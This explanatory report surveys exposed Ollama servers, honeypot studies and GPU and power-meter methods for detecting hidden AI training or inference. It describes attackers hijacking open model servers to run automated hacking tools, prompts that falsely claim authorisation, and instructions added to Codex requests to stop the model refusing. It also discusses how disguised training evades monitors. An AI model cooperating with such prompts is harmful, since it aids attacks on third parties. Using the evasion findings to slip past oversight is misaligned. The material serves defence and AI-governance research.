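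The number of addresses a scan finds can also be higher or lower than the number of machines. If an internet company gives a home server a new address every week, a year-long scan could count that machine 52 times. Several machines may also share an address, in which case a scan could count them as one.

Decoys distort even a one-day count. Censys found that over half of the 21,100 hosts it counted were in one of Amazon's networks, and that more than 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. A machine that appears to run dozens of unrelated services is probably a decoy meant to trap attackers, so Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, which halved the total.

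This rule would miss simpler decoys. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy imitates fewer than 20 services, and others imitate only Ollama. Xu and colleagues don't describe a step for removing decoys. The most common Ollama version in their data, a 2024 release with a well-known security flaw, became more prominent from October 2025. Xu and colleagues attribute such old versions to servers that people set up and then left alone. Decoys could explain part of the pattern, because a researcher who wants to attract attackers has a reason to advertise a vulnerable version.

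Censys also sent two short questions to its 10,600 remaining hosts, and only about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have responded too slowly or failed to load the model. An answer doesn't prove that a model is running, since a decoy can return a prepared reply.

### Where they are and what they run

The two long scans differ on who runs these servers. Xu and colleagues attribute 46.7% of their observations to ten cloud and hosting companies. SentinelLABS places 56% of its hosts on telephone and home internet networks under one classification but 32% under another, and could not classify 16% to 19%. Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues count a server again for every day it answers, which gives more weight to machines that are always on, while SentinelLABS counts each host once in these figures.

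Most of the models are small. Of those Censys found running, 87% were under 10 GB and about 1% were over 50 GB. By January 2026, about 6,400 addresses a day listed a 271 MB model. Few of these machines could support the most capable agents. SentinelLABS identified 5,000 more useful hosts, which answered 87% of the time and had models that could call software tools.

### Decoy servers as instruments

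A scan can find an open server but can't show who else uses it. A decoy server, often called a honeypot, has no legitimate users, so every request it receives comes from someone who went looking for a server or found it by chance.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days between June and September 2026. The decoys contained no model and sent prepared replies, though two could also do simple arithmetic and repeat a phrase. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of people.

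Another 56,063 requests tried to use a model. More than half were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, which visitors probably used to check whether the server worked. A few included tools for reading files or searching the web, as an agent's requests would. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack third parties, but this may be because the decoys didn't give real answers, so a program that needed them would have failed.

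Using a real model would keep such visitors longer but also give them working inference. Hammouchi and Lenzini reject that option for their decoy and accept that a visitor can expose it by asking a question that requires real reasoning.

Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026 at decoys run by the security company GreyNoise. Elzer and colleagues point out that research scanners also contact decoys, so some of a decoy's traffic comes not from attackers but from the same surveys that may count it as a real server.

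### Sysdig's June 2026 case

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone use a model on an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool prompted the model to identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, write code to exploit them and extract passwords from files. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct its design without access to the operator's computer.

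The requests came from software rather than a person typing. They required answers in fixed formats that another program could read, and repeated the same instructions dozens of times before a revised version replaced them. New stages also appeared during the first session of about eight and a half hours, so the operator was probably still developing the tool.

Three more sessions followed on 14 June from different addresses. Clark attributes all four to one operator because they came from home internet connections in India and used the same instructions and test targets. The instructions and targets are much stronger evidence than the location, though two people sharing the tool could have left the same record.

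Sysdig could not establish what the tool was for. Every target was on a private network, and some were practice applications the operator had apparently built. The instructions included a claim that the work was authorised, but anyone can write that in a prompt to make a model cooperate. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate use, but calls using someone else's server theft either way.

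The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama does not supply. Clark infers that the operator built the tool for paid services and then switched it to the free server.

### Zenity's three cases

Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, recorded three similar cases on its decoys. It places them between March and May 2026, but the individual dates it gives are all 19 or 20 March.

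| What the decoy recorded | What it could not establish |
|---|---|
| A prompt of 140,000 characters with the instructions of Strix, an autonomous agent for testing security, aimed at a real French auction site | Whether the site had agreed to a test, or whether the operator continued on another server |
| Definitions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI, a framework that lets a model operate hacking software | Whether the operator had a target |
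| 18 requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, with instructions meant to stop the model refusing work on websites' code | Whether any such work took place, since the user's messages were only tests such as "hello" |

In the first case, repeated instructions to retry suggested that a person was directing the agent. Zenity says its system blocked the attempt. In the second case, the operator checked which models were available before sending the tools, as someone preparing a new setup might.

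The third case shows how an investigator can check a client's identity. The requests named Codex as their source, but any program can send that name. Zenity Labs therefore ran Codex against its own servers and found that it sent requests with the same structure. The original requests also contained the name of a GitHub account, which Zenity thinks probably belonged to the operator. The account was anonymous, so it didn't identify a person.

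### What the owner of a hijacked server would see

The owner of a hijacked server would usually see much less than Sysdig or Zenity did. Clark expects the owner to notice extra computing and an open port, but not the attack the model is helping with.

The operator of an Ollama server is unlikely to learn from a bill that a stranger is using it. If the stranger runs the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day, the work would cost $150 a day at a provider, at the uncached token prices assumed earlier. If the operator owns the machine and its GPU draws an extra 300 watts around the clock, the added electricity is 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $1.08 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator who rents the machine would pay nothing extra.

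The timing is easier to notice. The server would log an entry about every 43 seconds, and the GPU would be busy while the owner slept. If the owner uses the model only during the day, a few nights of logs would be enough to raise suspicion. A company whose own agents work overnight would need to compare the log with those agents' requests.

Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that common container settings replace every visitor's address in each log entry with the container system's own internal address. An owner who sees only that address might mistake a stranger's requests for local ones.

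Prompts would be much better evidence, but Ollama doesn't normally log them. An owner can record them by putting a gateway in front of the server. The gateway can also require a password, which would have kept most strangers out. Zenity Labs recommends looking for very large requests, long lists of tools and requests for models that the server doesn't have. Large requests and long tool lists are also normal for a company's own agents, so the owner has to know what those agents send to tell them apart from strangers' requests.

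Unfamiliar models are another sign. Fishbein found 14 LocalAI servers with model names that an automated break-in tool had apparently left behind. The same article mentions a criminal operation that sells subscriptions to hijacked Ollama servers. The prompts on a hijacked server might come from many unrelated subscribers, so its owner could find ordinary questions in the log as well as attacks.

Many owners probably don't monitor their servers. For five security flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked servers running outdated software and found that at most 2.9% had installed a corrected version at the same address by the end of the study. The true share could be higher, because a server that changed address before updating would count as having disappeared. Since so many servers belong to a few hosting companies, Xu and colleagues suggest that those companies warn their customers.

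### Servers that no scan reaches

Scans find the servers that owners have left open, through carelessness or for convenience. Xu and colleagues' data doesn't include servers that are behind a firewall or password, use a different port, or have only an IPv6 address. More than 25% of the Ollama servers that Censys found were on other ports, so scanning only the usual port misses many open servers.

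Private servers probably far outnumber the visible ones. LeakIX says people have downloaded Ollama millions of times. Those downloads include repeats and abandoned copies, but if only a million installations were in use, the 13,254 addresses visible on an average day would be about 1.3% of them.

The visible servers are also unlikely to be typical, because someone who has paid for eight GPUs to run a capable agent has good reason to keep strangers from using them. Decoys also give a biased sample, because they attract people who want to use someone else's machine. If the example agent and its model run on the operator's own computer with Ollama's default settings, no scan will find the server and no decoy will receive any of the agent's 2,000 daily requests.

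## How does inference show in GPU readings and power draw?

A model server that no scan can reach still runs on a GPU, whose load and power use can be measured without the model's files or logs. The machine's owner can read the GPU's own reports of both, and a cloud host may be able to do the same on machines it rents out. An inspector with access to the building could also clamp a sensor around the GPU's power cable.

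### Reading and writing load the chip differently

Arithmetic speed limits prefill because the GPU can apply each batch of weights it fetches to many input tokens at once. During decode, the GPU has to fetch the weights again for every new output token, so memory speed becomes the limit.

*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between prefill and decode on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a typical model's weights, the GPU did about 95 calculations per byte fetched during prefill and about 8 during decode. Handling several requests together lets the GPU use the same weights for all of them, which reduces the imbalance between fetching data and calculating during decode but doesn't remove it. *HAWK* (2026) describes a GPU writing answers to 32 requests at once. In one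 step of the calculation, its memory was 62% busy and its matrix-arithmetic units only 35%.

Wang and colleagues' A100, running the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, took 1.24 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and about 45 milliseconds to write each new one. At those speeds, each request from the agent that makes 2,000 a day would need at least 6 seconds of prefill for its 20,000 input tokens and 45 seconds of decode for its 1,000 output tokens. That is longer than the 43 seconds between requests, so the GPU would have to overlap them and would never be idle. Someone watching its arithmetic and memory activity would see a short burst of heavy calculation with each request, on top of almost constant memory traffic.

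Power is a less reliable guide to the phase. *AIMeter* (2025) recorded prefill peaks nearly 90 watts above decode for Llama-2 7B, with a lower and less steady clock speed during prefill. But *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found about the same average power in both phases on a laptop GPU and a small Nvidia Jetson computer, because moving data also takes a lot of power. The results are compatible, since they come from different hardware and one compares peaks while the other compares averages. They suggest that an observer with only a power meter could not tell the phases apart on every machine.

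An observer who knows which model is running can roughly estimate how much it has written from the energy used. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that each output token added about 1.72 joules to the A100's energy use above idle. Raising the input from 16 to 2,048 tokens made almost no difference when the answer had 256 tokens. At that rate, the example agent's 2 million output tokens a day would take about 0.96 kilowatt-hours, plus an unknown amount for its much longer inputs. A model twice the size would use nearly twice the energy per token, so an observer who doesn't know the model could be wrong by a factor of two or more. More generally, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much computing took place.

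### What training adds

A training step has three parts. The forward pass runs text through the model, much as prefill does. The backward pass works out how each weight should change and needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference never includes the backward pass or the update.

The optimizer update is the most recognisable part of training, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They expect memory speed to limit the update, so the GPU's current is quieter than during the forward and backward passes and dips briefly at each update.

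A detector has to follow the load over time to recognise training, because a single measurement is not enough. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, another data-centre GPU. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio of calculations to bytes fetched was within the range for training. Prefill at one numerical precision matched training almost exactly.

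The timing of power draw can help distinguish inference from training, but the pattern depends on how people use the model. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second while H100 GPUs fine-tuned (further trained) a 70-billion-parameter model. The GPUs calculated together and then exchanged results, so their power rose and fell in step. The researchers describe inference for live users as shorter bursts separated by quiet periods, but they expect a GPU working through a prepared queue of requests to stay near its maximum power. Quiet periods therefore suggest that a server is waiting for requests, but their absence doesn't rule out inference.

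### The GPU's own readings or an external probe

Nvidia's GPUs report their condition through a software library called NVML. An external probe measures the current in the cable that feeds the GPU.

| | NVML readings | External current probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | GPU load, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data transfer | Changes in the current through the supply cable |
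| Readings per second | 1 in Rahman and Tajdari's tests; about 10 at most for power | About 200,000 to 10 million in the published tests |
| Cost | No extra hardware and no measurable slowdown | A probe and recorder at the GPU, and probably inspectors on site |
| Whom the observer must trust | Whoever controls the machine's software | Whoever controls the probe and its recordings |
| What it misses | Work outside the GPU and very short events | Steady current, and power that reaches the GPU through its slot |

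NVML's power readings are fairly accurate on modern GPUs. Vercellino and colleagues cite an error of about 5%. Their H100s used 72.5 watts when idle and have a limit of 700 watts, so an error of that size would not make a busy GPU look idle. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) mentions an earlier comparison with much larger errors, in which NVML-based energy figures differed from an external meter's by up to 73%. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVML gave only averaged power until a driver update in May 2023, and new values still appear only about ten times a second. An event shorter than a tenth of a second can fall between two readings.

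Rahman and Tajdari checked NVML against a smart plug that measured the power of a whole desktop computer. For 13 ordinary workloads, power at the plug rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt in the NVML reading. Some disguised training also used the CPU heavily. Only the plug could show that extra power, so using both would reveal more than either alone.

Whether an observer can trust NVML depends on who controls the machine. A cloud host controls the system beneath its customer's software, so it can take the readings itself. An inspector at a company's own data centre would rely on software the company could change. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will protect the readings from tampering, and their results apply to an untrusted operator only if it does. An inspector's own probe avoids relying on the company's software, but someone has to install it and keep it secure.

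*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how an observer could monitor a GPU without trusting either the GPU or the machine it is in. The method uses test computations whose timing and memory behaviour change when other work competes for the chip. These tests can indicate that a GPU is busy, but the work may be something other than running a model.

More detailed readings are possible, but collecting them slows a job much more. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 performance counters. Collecting those counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take at least 13 hours.

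### June 2026: readings from nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether NVML readings, taken once a second, could show that a GPU was training a model. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings from nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU.

| Type of work | Workloads | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 93 | 867 | Language and image models; 59 of the workloads were disguised |
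| Inference | 40 | 352 | Mostly language models, with some image and speech models |
| Other | 19 | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle GPUs |

Rahman and Tajdari give 19 other workloads in their text but 16 in a table, so the exact number is uncertain.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case. It divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as average power, how much the load varies and whether a pattern repeats. They tested it on runs that were not used to train the detector.

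The detector was 98.2% accurate overall. It recognised 98.9% of the 30-second windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those without. A day has 2,880 such windows, so a GPU that never trained anything would produce about 88 false alarms a day if errors were equally likely in every window. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in a few kinds of work.

The published error rates group inference with all other non-training work, so a window of inference that the detector mistook for rendering would still count as correct. The 98.2% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of inference that the detector recognised.

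On undisguised workloads, the detector was at least 99.4% accurate each time Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. It was much less reliable when they trained it on a single model, and its accuracy often fell below 50% when they trained it on a consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre GPU. An inspector would therefore need examples from a variety of GPU models before using such a detector on a new model.

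Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it recognised every case. When they withheld a family from the detector's training, the average detection rate was 92.2%, and 15 of the 20 families had rates of at least 90%. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for a disguise designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the detector worked.

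### September 2026: five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp monitored a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe called a Rogowski coil, a loop around the supply cables that senses the magnetic field of a changing current. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 510 were recorded during training, 170 during inference and 250 during other computing or while the GPU was idle. The training and inference traces covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

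The detector first tests whether a trace shows AI work and, if it does, then classifies the work as training or inference. It uses 30 features of the current's rhythm and frequencies, not its absolute size. On models absent from the detector's training data, it reached 97% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955.

For each class, the F1 score combines recall, another name for the detection rate, with precision, the share of traces given that label that really belong to the class:

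F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a dataset has 170 inference traces, and a detector labels 180 traces as inference, 160 of them correctly. Its precision would be 89%, its recall 94% and its F1 about 0.91. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so the 170 inference traces count as much as the 510 training traces. A detector that labelled every trace as training would be 54.8% accurate here, but its macro-averaged F1 would be 0.24.

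Gargiulo and Kulp's detector labelled 97% of traces correctly, but it may have recognised only 81% of the inference traces. Its unrounded accuracy of 96.6% implies about 32 wrong labels among the 930 traces. The 81% figure assumes that all 32 were inference traces mistaken for training, which would give a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.955, the published value. The paper does not give a full table of which classes the detector confused, and other mixtures of errors would also fit the published figures, so the true rate could be higher.

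A larger limitation is that the inference traces contain repeated prefill-style passes over 512 tokens and no decoding. The test therefore left out the phase that would take up most of the example agent's working time, about 45 of every 51 seconds on Wang and colleagues' A100. Each workload also ran in a continuous loop, without the pauses of a server waiting for its next request.

The probe may not need to be as fast as the one Gargiulo and Kulp used. Accuracy was still 94.6% when they reduced the recordings to about 38,000 samples a second. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the parts of a training step differed most clearly below 200 cycles a second. A much cheaper recorder might be enough, but NVML's ten power readings a second would be too slow to capture most of this signal.

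The pair also recorded 680 traces of training disguised by four methods. They trained the detector on three methods and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each method in turn. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the methods, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during an optimizer update raised the rate for that method to at least 98%.

### November 2026: checking current against a declaration

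In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that an operator had declared and looked for anything that didn't match, rather than teaching a detector what training looks like. To build the detector, an inspector needs recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do, but no examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples a second, using the same kind of GPU and probe as Gargiulo and Kulp. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson's detector measures how quickly random divisions of the data separate a new five-second window from the recorded examples, since unusual windows separate more quickly. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in another set of declared recordings would exceed it.

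The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows with training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when it flags three of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

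The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only about 28 minutes on decode and none on prefill. There were no false alarms during decode, but a test this short can't statistically rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The result is therefore of little use for estimating how often an inspector would have to investigate a busy inference server.

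The recordings of declared work also have to be complete. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the detector flagged every prefill window. When he used a few minutes of decode from a single day as the reference, it flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same recording. An operator that serves many models to changing numbers of users would have much more to record than Kimpson, who used a single model with only 168 million parameters.

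Those failures at least produce alarms that an inspector can investigate. Other errors in the reference raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no alarms during declared work. Training during the reference recording could also keep the monitor from detecting later training, much as abuse during a learning period can distort an account's baseline. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, then running known training to check that the monitor responds.

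An alarm shows only that the work differed from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared ordinary computing, and the scores for that computing overlapped with those for training. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions and may have an innocent explanation.

### Testing the September detector on new recordings

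Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published data. The original was trained only on data from ordinary work, while the hardened version was also trained on data from disguised training runs. The table shows how often each labelled Kimpson's recordings as training.

| Actual work | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
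| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |

The hardened detector misclassified all of the prefill as training because it had learned to catch disguised training. An inspector who chose this detector for its higher detection rate would accuse an honest operator whenever the operator's model processed a long input.

The decode result is better, but the table shows only that neither detector classified decode as training. They may have classified some or all of it as non-AI work rather than inference.

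The comparison is imperfect because the rebuilt detectors used fewer features and a lower sampling rate, and reached only 90.8% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own traces instead of 97%. Kimpson's much smaller model may also load the GPU differently. Even so, the gap between 2.4% and 100% shows how much a detector's errors can change on a new example of ordinary inference.

### Hidden training is not hidden inference

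Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson were mainly interested in agreements that would limit training but allow inference, so they tested whether an operator could disguise training as inference. None of them disguised inference as rendering, simulation or any other kind of computing. Their results show that undisguised inference is often recognisable, but they give no detection rate for inference that someone is trying to hide.

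The high detection rates for training don't apply to inference, because the detectors rely partly on activity that doesn't occur in inference. For example, the rule that improved detection in Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case looks for the weight updates that training requires, and inference leaves the weights unchanged. A detector would have to recognise inference from prefill and decode, which resemble other work that is heavy on arithmetic or memory.

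The first stage of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, which separates AI from other computing, matters most for finding inference. They tested it on 25 ordinary workloads, including sorting, copying data and several kinds of matrix multiplication. These are useful for checking whether other computing happens to look like AI, but none of them was inference disguised as something else.

Kimpson's experiment with prefill comes closest to a test for undeclared inference. The detector's reference recordings covered decode and idling but not prefill, and it flagged all the prefill as undeclared. An inspector might be able to use the same method on a site that has declared only scientific simulation. But the experiment used a single recording of undisguised prefill, and Kimpson did not test inference against reference recordings of other kinds of computing.

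Suppose the example agent's operator rents a GPU and tells the cloud host it is for rendering films. The host could reasonably question that claim based on the readings, especially if memory stays full and the load rises every 43 seconds. But if a detector found no AI work, the host would have little reason to trust that result, because no published miss rate applies to an operator who is hiding inference.

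### Chips and workloads that nobody tested

Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, not GPUs from AMD or Huawei or the AI chips that Google and Amazon design. The two studies with probes each used one H200. None of the three studies covers models that run on ordinary processors.

Scale is another gap, because Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight GPUs, while the largest models may need several such machines working together. They found training easier to recognise on several GPUs than on one, because the chips have to exchange data in distinctive ways. This may not be true of inference, which can run as many separate copies of a model with little communication between them. Kimpson has not tested using one probe on several GPUs at once, so it is unclear whether inspectors would need a probe for each chip.

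Real servers also run messier workloads than the test machines did. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics among the workloads they left out. When a server handles many users, one person's prefill can coincide with another's decode, which would blur the pattern a single request leaves. Kimpson ran training and inference on the same GPU at the same time, but none of the studies mixed inference with rendering or simulation. If two customers share a GPU, its total power or current can't be used to tell which of them is running a model.

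Light use may be even harder to detect. Someone who asks a local model ten questions a day could use the GPU for only a few minutes in total. A five-second window might capture one of those answers clearly, but only if the observer was recording at the time. Gargiulo and Kulp's traces cover only continuous work, so they can't show how well a detector would work on occasional use.

### Why the readings do not show purpose

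GPU readings are no better than token counts at showing what a model is being used for, because a GPU performs the same kinds of calculation whatever the prompt is about. Memory use might indicate the model's size, and timing might indicate an automated program, but neither distinguishes permitted use from abuse.

Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage, because a cloud host could check for training without reading its customers' data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite laboratory attacks that reconstructed users' text from some models' internal routing (the choice of which weights to use for each token). More intrusive measurements might therefore expose private prompts as well as the type of work.

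## What can be read from the power use of a building or data centre?

A building's electricity meter measures a GPU's load together with everything else in use there. What it can reveal about inference depends on how large the AI load is relative to the rest and how often the meter takes a reading. Smart meters usually report every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026), a study of electricity theft. The agent that makes 2,000 requests a day sends one about every 43 seconds, so even a 15-minute reading would combine about 21 requests.

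### How much energy would the example agent use?

Public figures for the energy used by one AI request differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists three from large companies: 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, 0.31 for a median query in a Microsoft study and 0.24 for a median Gemini text prompt. At those rates, 2,000 requests a day would use 0.48 to 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

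That is probably too low, because a typical prompt is much shorter than the agent's 20,000 tokens. In Garland and Heneghan's model of university use, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure for electricity use by the number of prompts people type underestimates the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one prompt can trigger several model calls.

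Measurements of energy per token give a better estimate. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPU energy use of 46 models. On one B200 GPU, Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for an average chat reply of 627 tokens and 2,192 joules for an average reasoning reply of 7,035 tokens. The reasoning replies also took more energy per token (0.312 joules, compared with 0.151 for chat), because long replies fill the GPU's memory and leave room for fewer at once.

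The estimate for the example agent assumes a 32-billion-parameter model on a provider's busy servers:

- At 0.312 joules per token, 2 million output tokens take about 0.17 kWh.
- At the speed that Wang and colleagues measured on an A100, reading 40 million input tokens takes about 12,100 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues report that a fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts, which gives 1.24 kWh.
- GPUs account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, according to Chung and colleagues, so the total of 1.42 kWh becomes 2.0 to 2.8 kWh for the whole site.

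| Where the agent's model runs | Energy per day |
|---|---|
| Busy provider, 95.7% of input cached | 0.3 to 0.5 kWh |
| Busy provider, no caching | 2.0 to 2.8 kWh |
| Operator's own A100 at 370 watts around the clock | 8.9 kWh for the GPU alone |

The estimate combines two generations of GPU and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The last row is higher because a GPU serving a single agent handles only one or two requests at a time. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can reduce the energy per token by a factor of three to five. For models with about 65 billion parameters, *Position* (2026) gives about 3.5 joules per token on an H100 that handles eight requests at once, or 1.2 joules with 4-bit weights. At those rates, the agent's output alone would take 1.9 kWh a day, or 0.7 kWh with 4-bit weights.

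### Three sizes of load

| | Desktop GPU at home | Eight-GPU server in an office | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed load | 300 watts | 6 to 10 kilowatts | Many megawatts |
| Ordinary load of similar size | A dehumidifier | An electric car charger | A factory |
| Can a meter show that something is running? | Perhaps, if it runs day and night | Usually, especially at night | Yes |
| Can a meter show that it is inference? | No | Not with ordinary readings | No, though a fast meter might reveal large-scale training |

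At home, a GPU that draws 300 watts around the clock adds 0.15 kWh to every half-hour reading and 7.2 kWh to every day. If a household normally uses 10 kWh a day and 150 watts overnight, its daily use would rise by 72% and its overnight load would triple. The change would be obvious to anyone who compared the readings with last month's. But a home with electric heating could easily use 7 kWh more on a cold day than on a mild one.

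A kettle or an oven draws several times as much power as the GPU, but only briefly, so the most noticeable sign is the steady load at night. A dehumidifier, a heated aquarium or a cryptocurrency miner could produce the same reading. Light use of a model would leave no visible sign. A GPU that runs a model for ten minutes a day uses 0.05 kWh, as much as a two-kilowatt kettle uses in 90 seconds.

*Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) cites a method that used household power readings to estimate how many people were in a three-person home. An analyst might also find that a load continues when everyone is out, but that wouldn't show which machine was responsible. A smart plug on the computer, like the one Rahman and Tajdari used, would measure its load separately, but someone would need access to the room to install it.

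**In an office**, an eight-GPU server is much easier to notice. Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts during training, on a server rated at 10.2. Their own servers had four H100 GPUs and levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts when running the language model Llama-3 70B, compared with about 0.42 when idle. Doubling the load while running the model suggests about 5.7 kilowatts for eight GPUs doing inference, not counting fans and other small parts.

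Suppose the office draws 20 kilowatts on a working afternoon and 4 at night. The server's extra 5.7 kilowatts might look like normal variation in the afternoon, but it would more than double the night load. Cooling would increase the load further, because nearly all of the server's electricity becomes heat. If the air conditioning uses one unit of electricity to remove three units of heat, it would draw another 1.9 kilowatts. A car charger could produce a similar rise, but the rise would end when the battery was full.

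The office meter would be a poor guide to how many tokens the server produced. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, power levelled off at fewer than 100 requests a second, while token output kept rising until the request rate approached 1,000. A long period at full power therefore shows that the server was busy, but its output could have varied widely. Rendering or simulation could produce the same reading.

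### What does a data centre's load look like?

An electricity supplier knows about a data centre that draws many megawatts, because it has to provide the connection. Network operators also notice sudden changes in demand. Vercellino and colleagues describe an incident in Virginia in 2024 in which 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load left the grid within 82 seconds, after a fault on a power line. It is harder to work out what the computers in a data centre of this size are doing.

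Data centre operators rarely publish their power readings, so Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of power use at a one-megawatt inference data centre with 284 servers. They combined power measurements from their own servers with request patterns published by Microsoft's Azure cloud service. When 40% of the servers were in use on average, the site drew a mean of 0.39 megawatts and a peak of 0.80 megawatts. The load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays than at weekends. At 80% average use, this pattern was weaker because the servers were often full.

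A daily cycle like this is weak evidence of inference. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a ten-megawatt site that only trained and fine-tuned models, and its load followed a daily cycle too, because people submit more jobs during the day. The cycles in both simulations come from the demand data the researchers put in, so comparing the two sites doesn't test whether someone could tell them apart from real meter readings. The simulations also leave out cooling.

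Peak power is no more reliable as a clue. An earlier study of real cloud servers, which Vercellino and colleagues cite, found that training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%. In the simulations, the inference site peaked higher, at 80% of its rated power, compared with 73% for the training site.

The meter also can't show a single customer's activity. The example agent's 2.0 to 2.8 kWh a day would be 0.02% to 0.03% of the simulated site's consumption at 40% use. Even a whole institution can be a small load. Garland and Heneghan estimate that AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students takes about 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1. The central figure averages about two kilowatts. The providers' data centres use that electricity, so none of it appears on the university's meter.

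### Looking for the rhythm of training

A data centre's power use can reveal more if the meter takes readings often enough. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues look for the pattern that training produces as GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In large runs, the cycle repeats about once a second, and published measurements suggest that power drops by about 30% during each exchange.

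Inference has no such common rhythm in their model. Kimpson and colleagues give it an average load of half the peak power and add three kinds of variation:

- Decode causes irregular fluctuations, because the group of requests that a server is handling changes at every step.
- Some models use different parts of their weights for different tokens, so the size of the fluctuations slowly rises and falls.
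- Prefill adds short bursts at random times, as new requests arrive.

Inference and training can therefore fluctuate by similar amounts, but training concentrates its fluctuation near one frequency. The difference grows with the number of servers. If 10,000 servers each vary independently by one kilowatt, most of the ups and downs cancel out and the total varies by about 100 kilowatts. If they rise and fall together, the total varies by ten megawatts.

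Real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a GPU overheats, so the detector has to follow the rhythm as it changes. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it calculates how strongly each frequency stands out:

contrast = ln(strength at that frequency / median strength of all frequencies searched).

It then finds the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

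score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps) / number of frames.

Each step is 0.0625 cycles a second. Subtracting the steps gives a higher score to a rhythm that drifts gradually than to a path that jumps between unrelated fluctuations. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm.

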